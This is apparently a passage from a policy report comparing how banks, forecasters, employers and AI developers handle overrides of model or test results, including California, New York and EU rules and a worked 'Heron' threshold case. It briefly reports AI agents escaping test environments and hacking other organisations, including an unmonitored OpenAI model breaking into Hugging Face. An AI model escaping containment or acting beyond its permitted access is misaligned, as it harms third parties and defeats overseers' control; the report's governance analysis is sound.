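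The Basel Committee's current rule on overrides, a single paragraph in its *IRB approach*, took effect on January 1, 2023. If staff rate borrowers by expert judgment, the bank must set out when officers may override the rating, by how much, and which officers may do so. If a model produces the ratings, the bank must have guidelines for monitoring overrides and name the people responsible for approving them. For both kinds of rating, the bank must "identify overrides and separately track their performance". The rule sets no maximum number of overrides.

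Suppose that a bottling company asks for a loan of €2 million. The bank's model looks at its accounts and payment history and puts it in grade 5 of 7, where about 2% of borrowers default within a year. The loan officer knows that the company has since signed a ten-year contract with a supermarket chain, and thinks it belongs in grade 4, where about 1% default. (The company and all the figures are invented.)

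The officer starts with the bank's written guidance on combining judgment with the model's results, which the Basel rules also require. The rules require the officer to take account of relevant information that the model leaves out, such as the new contract. Healthy profits would be a poor reason for an override because the model already includes them. US probation officers often overrode risk scores because of factors the scores already included.

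The officer can't settle the rating alone, because someone who does not directly stand to benefit from the loan must complete or approve it. Suppose a manager in the credit risk department reads the contract and agrees to grade 4. The bank records the date, the method, the key data and the person responsible, and marks the rating as an override. The bank also needs to keep the model's original grade so that it can later check whether the officer's grade was better.

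The officer might have avoided all this by raising the sales figure in the model until it produced grade 4. But the bank's guidelines must also cover cases where staff altered the inputs or left out a variable, which is the kind of manipulation Cohen and colleagues feared in criminal justice.

The bank has to rate the company again within a year, or sooner if something important changes, such as the supermarket cancelling the contract. If the company defaults, the bank must keep a record of when and how. The bank can learn almost nothing about the officer's judgment from one loan, because a company with a 2% chance of default will nearly always repay. But suppose the bank has moved 1,000 borrowers from grade 5 to grade 4 over the years. About 10 of those borrowers should default within a year of the change if the officers were right, and about 20 if the model was right. If the true default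 rate were 1%, 20 or more would default by chance less than 1% of the time. That calculation assumes defaults are independent, but they cluster in recessions, so the bank should also compare these borrowers with those the model itself put in grade 4.

A unit independent of the lending staff tests the ratings, managers receive reports comparing actual defaults with expected ones, and auditors review the system at least once a year. A bank that breaks the rules must either show that the breach is immaterial or agree with its regulator on a plan to fix it. If it does neither, the regulator will reconsider whether the bank may use its own ratings and can consider demanding extra capital in the meantime. National regulators put the Basel text into effect. For example, *Credit Risk* (2025), a guideline from Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, follows the text closely and cites its paragraph numbers.

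The rule is enforceable mainly because a default is a definite event that the bank is sure to notice, and because a regulator can take away something valuable. But if an officer moves a borrower into a higher-risk grade and the bank then refuses the loan, nobody learns whether the borrower would have repaid. A bank that records only the loans it made will therefore learn more about overrides that lowered a borrower's risk grade than about those that raised it.

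Defaults can also be too rare to test a bank's ratings. A bank with 200 very safe borrowers, each with a 0.05% chance of default in a year, would expect one default every ten years. The Basel Committee (2026) has separate guidance on checking ratings for groups of borrowers who seldom default. AI developers' decisions about catastrophic risks are more like these loans than like the bottling company's.

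The rule makes no exception for cautious overrides. In a note added in December 2022, the Basel Committee accepted that banks short of data on climate risks might rely partly on conservative expert judgment, but said the rule on overrides still applied. A bank that lowers a coastal hotel's rating as a precaution should therefore track that decision like any other override. We can't tell from these requirements how accurate banks' overrides are, and the override paragraph does not require banks to publish the results.

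### Adjusting sales forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. The forecasts came from four companies: a retailer and manufacturers of medicines, food and cleaning products. At each company, software forecast each product's sales from its past sales. Staff then met to review the forecasts and changed some of them, for example because they knew about a coming promotion.

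In three of the four companies, the changes made the forecasts more accurate on average, so human judgment did better here than in most studies of criminal justice. The effect of the changes is also easier to measure, because the researchers had the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales for each product and period, and changing a forecast has little effect on demand. In criminal justice, closer supervision may prevent the crime an officer predicted.

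An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), has detailed figures for the three manufacturers. The forecast error is the gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales.

| | Staff raised the forecast | Staff lowered the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 4,013 | 3,392 |
| Average error, before and after | 29.1% → 39.6% | 46.9% → 26.6% |
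| Median error, before and after | 20.2% → 17.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Changed in the wrong direction | 34% | 28% |

A change is in the wrong direction if, for example, the software forecasts 1,000 units, staff raise this to 1,100 and the company sells 950. The software's forecast was already too high, so any increase would make it worse.

Lowering forecasts reduced both the typical error and the average error. Raising them reduced the typical error slightly but made the average error much larger, because some of the increases were badly wrong. Measuring error as a percentage of actual sales exaggerates those cases. A forecast of 500 for a product that sells 100 has an error of 400%, while a forecast that is too low can't have an error above 100%. But a larger share of increases than decreases also went in the wrong direction, and the percentage measure doesn't affect that comparison.

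Fildes and Goodwin (2007) argue in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that staff who estimate the effect of a promotion tend to be too optimistic because they share the enthusiasm of their colleagues in sales and marketing. The same staff are more realistic about bad news. They also find a reason for every movement in a sales graph, including the random ones.

Large changes were more often in the right direction than small ones. When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast, the direction was right for 74% of the larger half of the increases and 55% of the smaller half, which is little better than chance. For decreases, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin think that people make a large change only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Staff seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job. A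 consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings changed more of the forecasts that came up early, before they got tired.

This is a problem for the idea of limiting the size of overrides, which Duwe and Rocque proposed for risk scores in criminal justice. In these companies, a size limit would have blocked many of the most useful changes and still allowed the small, needless ones. A minimum size might work better, although staff could get around it by exaggerating a small change.

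A limit on the direction of changes looks more promising. If the manufacturers had banned increases, the average error across all the forecasts that staff changed would have fallen by about 9 percentage points, instead of the 3.6 points that the changes actually achieved. Fildes and Goodwin report a gain of over 20 points from a ban, but that is an average over only the forecasts that staff lowered. They consider a complete ban unrealistic for most companies and recommend more care and better market information.

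The retailer's staff often estimated how much stock would be enough in all but the most extreme weeks, then recorded that as a sales forecast. The average error rose from 32% to 65% when they raised a forecast, but this doesn't show that they were bad at predicting sales. An organisation can lose the ability to check its overrides in this way if it uses one number for two decisions.

All four companies found out within weeks whether a change had helped, but they made little use of the information. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for changes, yet none of the four that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. Staff also did not seem to learn much from their mistakes. If they had changed a product's forecast in the wrong direction one month and raised it the next, the increase was wrong 43% of the time, compared with 34% for increases in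 general. This difference may arise because some products are harder to predict. But the 2006 paper also describes an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making harmful changes while a display showed them that the changes were costing them money.

Records of outcomes are therefore not enough unless someone has to act on them. *Against your better judgment?*, another report on the survey and the four companies, recommends that organisations limit changes to statistical forecasts, require managers to justify any changes in writing, and assess the results.

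The main findings have held up in a larger sample. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, and increases were again more likely to reduce accuracy. There was little sign that staff made good use of information the software lacked. A statistical correction for their usual bias improved the forecasts. A company could make a simple version of this correction by halving staff's future increases if sales had typically risen by only half as much as they predicted. To do this, it would need to know how the earlier forecasts had turned out.

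### What happens when people can change a forecast only slightly

None of these companies tested a limit on the size of changes, but *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested one in experiments. The experiments were meant to solve a different problem. People often abandon a statistical model once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if their own forecasts are worse.

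Participants predicted the percentile real high school students had scored in on a maths test (the percentage of students who did worse). They received nine facts about each student and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. The researchers told them the model's average error, which was 17.5 percentiles. Some of those who chose the model had to accept its forecasts as they were, while others could change them within a limit.

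| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, laboratory study (288 people) | Chose the model, online study (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | Not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | Not tested | 68% |

People wanted some control over the model's forecasts but hardly cared how much. Almost as many chose to use the model when they could change its forecasts by at most two percentiles as when they could change them by up to ten, and those who accepted a limit used only about half of the change it allowed. The groups that could make changes were more accurate overall than the groups that could not, because more of their members used the model.

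The third study, with 818 people, separated the effect of choosing the model from the effect of changing its forecasts. In the first round, the researchers decided at random who had to accept the model's forecasts, who could change them by up to ten percentiles and who could change them freely. Those who had to accept them did significantly better than those who could change them freely, and about as well as those who could change them within the limit.

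Participants then saw how they had done and chose a method for a second round. The average error was 17.9 percentiles for those who made limited changes to the model's forecasts, 18.2 for those who used the model alone, 20.3 for those who changed its forecasts freely and 24.5 for those who ignored it. People picked their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the researchers had randomly offered each person either limited or free changes, and people offered limited changes were more accurate.

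So the limit kept people using the model and stopped them from making its forecasts much worse, but it didn't help them improve on it. Participants were as satisfied with limited changes as with complete freedom. An organisation that can require its staff to follow a model would gain less from allowing limited changes, although Dietvorst and colleagues warn that staff may resent such a rule and press for a change.

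The experiments did not test the best reason for an override, which is that a person has important information missing from the model. Participants had the same nine facts as the model, so none of them could know about anything like a broken leg or a supermarket contract. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large changes may improve accuracy when people have important extra information, and that they did not test professional forecasters. Such information probably explains why large changes helped in the manufacturers' forecasts. A tight limit suits people who have only the information in the model, but it should come with a way to make a larger change when someone has solid new evidence.

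The limit was easy to enforce because participants had to enter forecasts within the permitted range. The researchers could also measure the effect exactly because they knew every student's actual score in advance, whereas a company making a real forecast doesn't yet know the outcome.

### Managers who hire against the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. Applicants took an online test of skills, personality and fit for the job, which rated them green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). The companies encouraged hiring managers to use these ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

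After companies introduced the test, new employees stayed about 25% longer. This matters because the typical worker in these jobs leaves after 99 days and spends the first several weeks in paid training.

To measure overrides, the researchers counted one exception for every applicant a manager passed over in favour of someone with a worse colour, counting separately for each person hired. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and number of jobs to get the manager's exception rate. Suppose that five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of three greens, which makes three exceptions. The worst possible choice, two reds and a yellow, would have made 19, so the exception rate is 3/19, or 16%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

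Without this adjustment, a manager with few green applicants would look more inclined to override the test than one with many. The researchers also compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants. Their data covered about 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after testing began.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate was associated with about 6% shorter employment. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that workers would stay about 15% longer at a company whose managers seldom made exceptions (the 10th percentile) than at one whose managers often did (the 90th percentile). If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer.

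Some of the exceptions may have innocent explanations. The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have ignored the test. The result held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The researchers also found some applicants whom managers had passed over one month and hired later. Greens who had lost out to a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than that applicant did, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed 4% longer, but this estimate was too imprecise to mean much. These comparisons come close to showing what would have happened if the manager had followed the test. They cover only people who were still available later, who may have been unusually keen on the job,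 though the researchers found no link between a delayed start and how good a worker turned out to be.

A manager might reply that long tenure isn't all that makes a good employee. Someone who works fast and leaves after three months could be worth more than someone slow who stays for six. Judging hires by tenure also favours the test, since the company that sold it advertised its ability to reduce turnover.

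Hoffman and colleagues examined output per hour, such as calls handled, for 62,427 workers at six of the companies. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers. The estimated effect on speed was slightly negative, and the data ruled out more than a very small benefit, so managers were probably not giving up longer tenure to get faster workers. They could still have been choosing people who made fewer errors or were kinder to customers, which output per hour doesn't measure. Getting on with the team or the boss matters less here than in most jobs, because these workers did their tasks alone and the hiring managers generally didn't supervise them.

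The study provides stronger support for limiting managers who make many exceptions than for banning exceptions by all managers. The researchers did not assign discretion at random, and an average can hide a few managers with excellent judgment. Hoffman and colleagues note that limits could demoralise managers and that discretion may be more valuable in complex, highly skilled jobs.

The companies did not limit exceptions, but they had most of the information they would need to do so. The test score existed before the manager's decision, the records identified the manager, and the date a worker left was hard to dispute. Because most workers left within months, a company could soon compare each manager's exceptions with how long the workers stayed. It would not learn how long the applicants it never hired would have stayed, so a manager who wrongly rejected a good green applicant would seldom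 find out.

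## What California, New York and the European Union require

Banks track their overrides partly because regulators can penalise them if they don't. AI developers could break their own frameworks without legal penalty until January 2026, when California began legally requiring developers to follow them. The European Union gained the power to fine developers in August 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. None of the three has a rule specifically for overrides, so a developer that sets aside a test result has to work out its obligations from broader duties to keep its promises, publish results and explain decisions.

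### California's duty to follow a published framework

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies in full to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, describes SB 53 as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers.

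Under SB 53, a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The developer must describe how it defines and assesses capability thresholds, but the law does not prescribe any threshold or test.

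Several other duties affect overrides:

- A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- By the time it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can contain these.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. The default schedule is every three months, but the developer can specify another reasonable one.
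- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, that is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so publicity and legal costs are probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

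Anthropic's statement in August that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2" shows how hard the rule on misleading statements could be to apply. A prosecutor could point out that Anthropic privately thought the figure might be above two. Anthropic could reply that its estimate was just under two and that it made the statement in good faith. It could also argue that automated AI research is not on California's list of catastrophic risks, unless the research leads to one of the listed harms. That argument would be weaker in Europe, because the Code of Practice counts AI that autonomously improves AI models as a possible source of loss of control.

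SB 53 also protects employees who report problems if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes many of those who test for dangerous capabilities. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

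This part of the law does not include outside evaluators on the list of people an employee can tell. It protects an employee who takes evidence to the Attorney General much more clearly than one who takes the same evidence to an outside evaluator such as METR. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed was partly about what one of them had told METR.

### Whether a judgment clause makes the duty easy to meet

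Suppose two companies test identical models and both find that volunteers with the model's help succeed 2.4 times as often as those without it. The first company's framework counts a model as over the threshold if that ratio is at least two. The second company's framework has a committee decide after considering all the evidence. Both companies class their models as below the threshold because they think the task was too easy. The first company has broken its framework and could face a fine, while the second has followed its framework, provided the committee considered all the evidence.

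SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to avoid exact rules. OpenAI's clause on holistic judgment is older than the law, but any company's lawyers would now be reluctant to replace such a clause with a numerical threshold. A broad clause also weakens protection for employees. An employee who thinks a determination is wrong can't easily claim that the company violated the law if the framework left the decision to the committee. The employee would instead need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public.

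The duty still has some force, because even a vague framework usually contains definite promises about procedure. For example, an outsider can check whether a company published a report it had promised. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) covers a complaint of this kind. The Midas Project claimed in September that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. This claim is easier to check than the group's earlier complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended on the meaning of an ambiguous phrase.

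A judgment clause also doesn't protect a company that lies about its reasons. If the committee's messages showed that it cleared the model to meet a launch date, a public statement that the science supported the decision would hardly be in good faith. But an investigator would have to obtain those messages. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, but has no similar rule for a committee's notes or a dissenting opinion.

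California has begun legal action against OpenAI over an accident, not a determination. In late September, the Attorney General served the company an investigative subpoena about the Hugging Face break-in, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued in November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. If the court examines those claims closely, its decision could show developers how careful they need to be when describing their own safety work.

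### How the European Code treats acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, the large-scale risks these models pose. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to its own text (*Code of Practice*, unofficial online edition, Zacherl 2025).

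Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must first set out in its framework how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For four risks (CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), it must define tiers of capability, which work much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must also justify why using these tiers will keep the risk acceptable.

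The developer still chooses the tiers, and the Code doesn't define "measurable". A developer could argue that experts can measure whether a model would "significantly help" an amateur, although two groups of experts might well disagree. The Code lets a developer update its criteria after seeing a model's results. The developer must explain the change in a changelog and, within five business days of approving the new version, send it in full to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

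When the developer applies its criteria, it must add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, improvements in the model after testing, and safeguards that people find ways around. The margin must also reflect the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which comes close to Meehl's advice to count how often experts are right. If later tests had reversed three of a company's last ten rule-outs, for example, the company should need much stronger evidence for the next one. The Code doesn't explain how to calculate the margin, and few companies have the records to do it well.

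A developer may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again. Because the decision takes safeguards into account, a developer can acknowledge that a model has reached a dangerous tier and still release it if the safeguards are good enough. That should reduce the pressure to deny that the model has reached that tier, at least when the safeguards are ready.

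Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. It exempts a developer whose model is no more dangerous than another that already counts as safe, or who searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty. By contrast, Anthropic's policy guarantees outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

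The developer must then explain its decision in a Model Report. The report must justify in detail why the developer accepted the risk, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how the developer made the decision and used outside evaluators' findings. It must also include all relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from the outside evaluators. The AI Office gets the report with only the redactions that national security law requires, but the public may get just a summary.

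A broad judgment clause is less useful to a company in Europe than in California. The committee can still weigh all the evidence, but the company has to justify the committee's conclusion to a regulator that can see the scores and disagree. The company must also assess its own compliance at least once a year and record every departure from its framework, with the reasons. It doesn't have to send that assessment to the AI Office automatically, but the office can ask for records of key decisions.

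How much this achieves depends on whether the AI Office has enough experts to challenge a long technical report. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also warned that European law lacked appropriate protection for whistleblowers in this area. The Code lists a ban on retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture.

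### The Commission's first inquiries

The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The Commission had not fined any developer under these powers by early December. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that officials were still assessing the replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January.

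The dispute over the Commission's authority also matters for capability thresholds. The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered these incidents. The Code covers the development and internal use of models as well as their sale. But if the exemption protects most work inside a laboratory, the Commission will find it harder to question determinations about AI research, where much of the danger arises before a company releases anything.

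### New York from January 2027

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the original text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, and legislators negotiated some stricter provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

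Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, another law firm's briefing, describes the framework and transparency report duties as identical to California's, but the wording differs slightly. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles thresholds, while SB 53 requires only a description of its approach. A regulator could cite "in detail" to object to a framework that just promises holistic judgment.

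The other differences are clearer:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
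| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No |

The new office may be the difference that matters most for overrides. It can consider additional reporting requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks, so it might be able to require notice of each override without a new law. Its power to decide what a framework must contain is less clear. A bill introduced in May, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. A separate New York State Senate bill, *An Act to amend the general business law*, covers outside verifiers that developers would hire to check whether they had followed their frameworks.

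State requirements may expand, or Congress may remove them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law, and Cooley reports that the White House is urging Congress to override state AI laws.

### Heron under the three regimes

Suppose Heron's developer is large enough to be covered by both state laws and has signed the European Code. On February 12, 2027, its committee classes Heron as below the biological weapons threshold, although the volunteer trial's ratio of 2.4 is above the framework's cut-off of two. The company plans to release Heron everywhere on March 1 without the extra filters.

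| | California and New York | European Union, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must write | Summaries of the assessment, its results, outside evaluators' involvement and other steps taken under the framework | A detailed justification with the safety margin, the conditions that would undermine it, how the company decided, and the full results |
| Who must receive it | The public | The AI Office, with a summary for the public if necessary |
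| Deadline | March 1 | March 1, or up to March 22 for the full report if the AI Office trusts the company's good faith and gets an interim report first |

Under both state laws, the release would break the developer's duty to follow its framework, because the framework has a fixed rule and no exception. A good explanation would not change that. Yet the developer doesn't have to notify any state official of the override or explain it in the public summary. Writing only that Heron was below the threshold would be unwise, since readers who didn't know about the 2.4 could fairly call that misleading.

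The committee could try to avoid the breach by raising the required ratio from two to three on February 12. The developer would have to get the new framework and the reasons for the change to the AI Office by February 19, before the release. In California and New York, it would have until March 14 to publish them, almost two weeks after people started using Heron. Neither state law specifies which version of the framework applies in the meantime.

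The regimes also differ in what they require if the committee turns out to be wrong. Suppose a harder trial in June also gives a ratio of 2.4. That would undermine the reason for clearing Heron. Under the Code, the developer would then have to reassess the risk, update its Model Report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. Under the state laws, it would not have to publish another transparency report until it released a new or substantially modified model.

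## Rules for overrides compared across the cases

California, New York and the European Union leave AI developers to decide who may override a test result and on what grounds. The table compares the developers' own rules with those in the other fields.

| | Who may override | Direction | Grounds | Record | Approval | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either | None listed | Risk Report, with internal criticism | Board and Trust, only if the case relies on marginal risk | Later Risk Reports; yearly review of procedure |
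| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, with the advisory group's advice | Either | All available evidence | Advisory group's decision and reasoning | None needed, but the board can reverse | Six-monthly decision on updating a model's report |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed internal body | Either | Scores, expert opinion, other information | Response plan after an alert | The same unnamed body | New assessment if a later version gains meaningful capabilities |
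| xAI (2025 conditions) | Nobody, if it applies the numbers as written | Neither | None | Published scores | None | Same refusal test on later models |
| US federal probation | Officers | Either, but about 99% upward | Four listed groups, or a written reason | Written justification | Supervisor | Researchers' study of new arrests |
| Banks (Basel) | Loan officers | Either | Relevant facts the model leaves out | Date, key data, person responsible | Someone who does not gain from the loan | Separate tracking of overridden ratings |
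| Sales forecasting | Forecasting staff | Either | Any | Few useful reasons | Review meeting | Actual sales, which companies hardly used |
| Hiring | Managers | Towards lower-rated applicants | Any | Test rating and person hired | None | Researchers' study of how long people stayed |

Nearly all of these organisations let people use judgment after they see the result. xAI is the exception among the four AI developers, and METR found that only xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks in their policies. Anthropic and OpenAI require staff to make a written case, which is more than the forecasters or hiring managers had to do.

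The rules differ most on approval and later checks. Loan officers and AI executives can both gain from a lower-risk rating, but only banks must involve someone in the approval who would not gain from it, and only they must track overrides separately. Google DeepMind's arrangements are the hardest to assess. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, points out that the company does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

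None of the AI developers' current policies sets a higher standard for downward overrides than for upward ones. This is a serious gap because mistakes in the two directions have very different consequences.

### Why direction matters

Suppose a model scores above the cut-off and a committee wants to clear it anyway. If the model is actually safe, following the rule restricts it needlessly, which causes a loss of F. If the model is dangerous, clearing it causes a loss of M, the expected harm that the safeguards would have prevented.

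Let p be the chance that the override is right, given everything the committee knows. Let F be the loss from following the rule when the override is right, and M the loss from overriding when it is wrong. The expected loss is pF from following the rule and (1 − p)M from overriding it. Overriding is better only if (1 − p)M is less than pF, which means p must exceed M/(M + F).

In an upward override, a developer treats a model as dangerous even though it scored below the cut-off. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous. Following the rule causes a loss of M if the model is dangerous, and overriding it causes a loss of F if it is not. The expected losses are pM and (1 − p)F, so overriding is better if p exceeds F/(M + F).

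| Cost of a wrongly cleared model | Confidence needed to override downward | Confidence needed to override upward |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to a needless restriction | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times as high | 91% | 9% |
| 50 times as high | 98% | 2% |
| 1,000 times as high | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Every row follows the same policy of restricting the model whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds F/(M + F). When M is 50 times F, that threshold is about 2%, so a committee that sees a 5% chance of danger should restrict the model whatever the test result. A committee that is 90% sure that a model that failed the test is safe should also restrict it, because a 10% chance of danger remains.

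Nobody can measure M precisely, and it covers only harm that the safeguards would stop. If filters would prevent only half the harm, an M-to-F ratio of 50 falls to 25 and the required confidence falls to 96%. F is small when the safeguards already exist, as they did for Claude Opus 4. If that cut F to a fifth of its value, a ratio of 50 would become 250, and a downward override would need 99.6% confidence.

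Restrictions can also reduce safety somewhat. OpenAI warned that its safeguards for Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. A developer should count that harm in F along with lost sales.

Underestimating a model can be expensive even without a catastrophe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each type of work before restarting it. It described the cost and delay to its research as "great". There is no sign that anyone had overridden a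 test, but wrongly lowering a test result could lead to similar cost and delay.

### Why a good record cannot prove 98%

A company might argue that its committee has earned the right to override test results because its past decisions turned out well. To support a claim of 98% accuracy, the company would need about 150 downward overrides without an error, because a committee that was wrong 2% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making 150 without a mistake. After one error, the company would need about 240 overrides in total to support the claim equally well.

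A company that makes 30 determinations a year, three of them downward overrides, would need 50 years to reach 150 downward overrides. Ten overrides without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. Five similar companies could reach 150 in ten years by pooling their records, but they would be combining different tests and committees.

Even those figures assume that somebody discovers every error, which would require a better test of each model the committee had cleared.

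Upward overrides need a different standard. If a missed danger (M) does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm (F), a company breaks even when one upward override in 51 is right. Showing that 45 of a company's last 50 upward overrides were unnecessary would therefore not show that the company was too cautious.

Since a record can't justify a downward override, the justification has to come from evidence about the particular model. In Heron's case, a high score on the written questions raised the chance that the model was dangerous from 10% to about 35%. To bring that chance below 2%, the committee would need new evidence about 26 times as likely if Heron were harmless as if it were dangerous. A low score on a follow-up test would be enough if 80% of harmless models scored low on it and only 3% of dangerous ones did. An expert's impression that the questions were too easy would rarely be that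 informative.

### Limits on number and size

A cap on the number of overrides, like those recommended for criminal justice tools, would work badly for AI because tests go out of date so quickly. Staff who reached the cap might also start to call overrides "interpretations". Supporters of a cap have a fair point that a company that overrides half its results has no real rule, but counting overrides would reveal this without a cap. The rules could also use the count, for example by requiring a developer that has overridden the same test downward twice to replace it before testing again. A cap on upward overrides would be worse, because it would block decisions that can be worth making even when they are usually wrong.

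The case for limiting the size of overrides is stronger. The developer could set a band of scores just below the cut-off before testing begins. A model that scored in the band would count as over the cut-off unless further tests cleared it. A result above the cut-off would stand unless the board approved an override based on substantial new evidence.

A band starting 10% below the cut-off would have covered both Claude Opus 4's result of 2.53 against a cut-off of 2.8 and Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2. But 10% is easy to choose after seeing those results, so a developer would have to commit to a width and publish its cut-offs in advance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, notes that OpenAI's framework does not discuss the details of its capability tests.

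Many tests are too imprecise for a narrow band to make much sense. Heron's trial had 80 volunteers, and the 95% interval for its ratio of 2.4 runs from about 0.9 to 6. With 400 volunteers and the same success rates, the interval would still run from about 1.6 to 3.7. A band wide enough to cover the uncertainty would include almost any plausible result, so a developer may need to run a larger trial before a band is useful.

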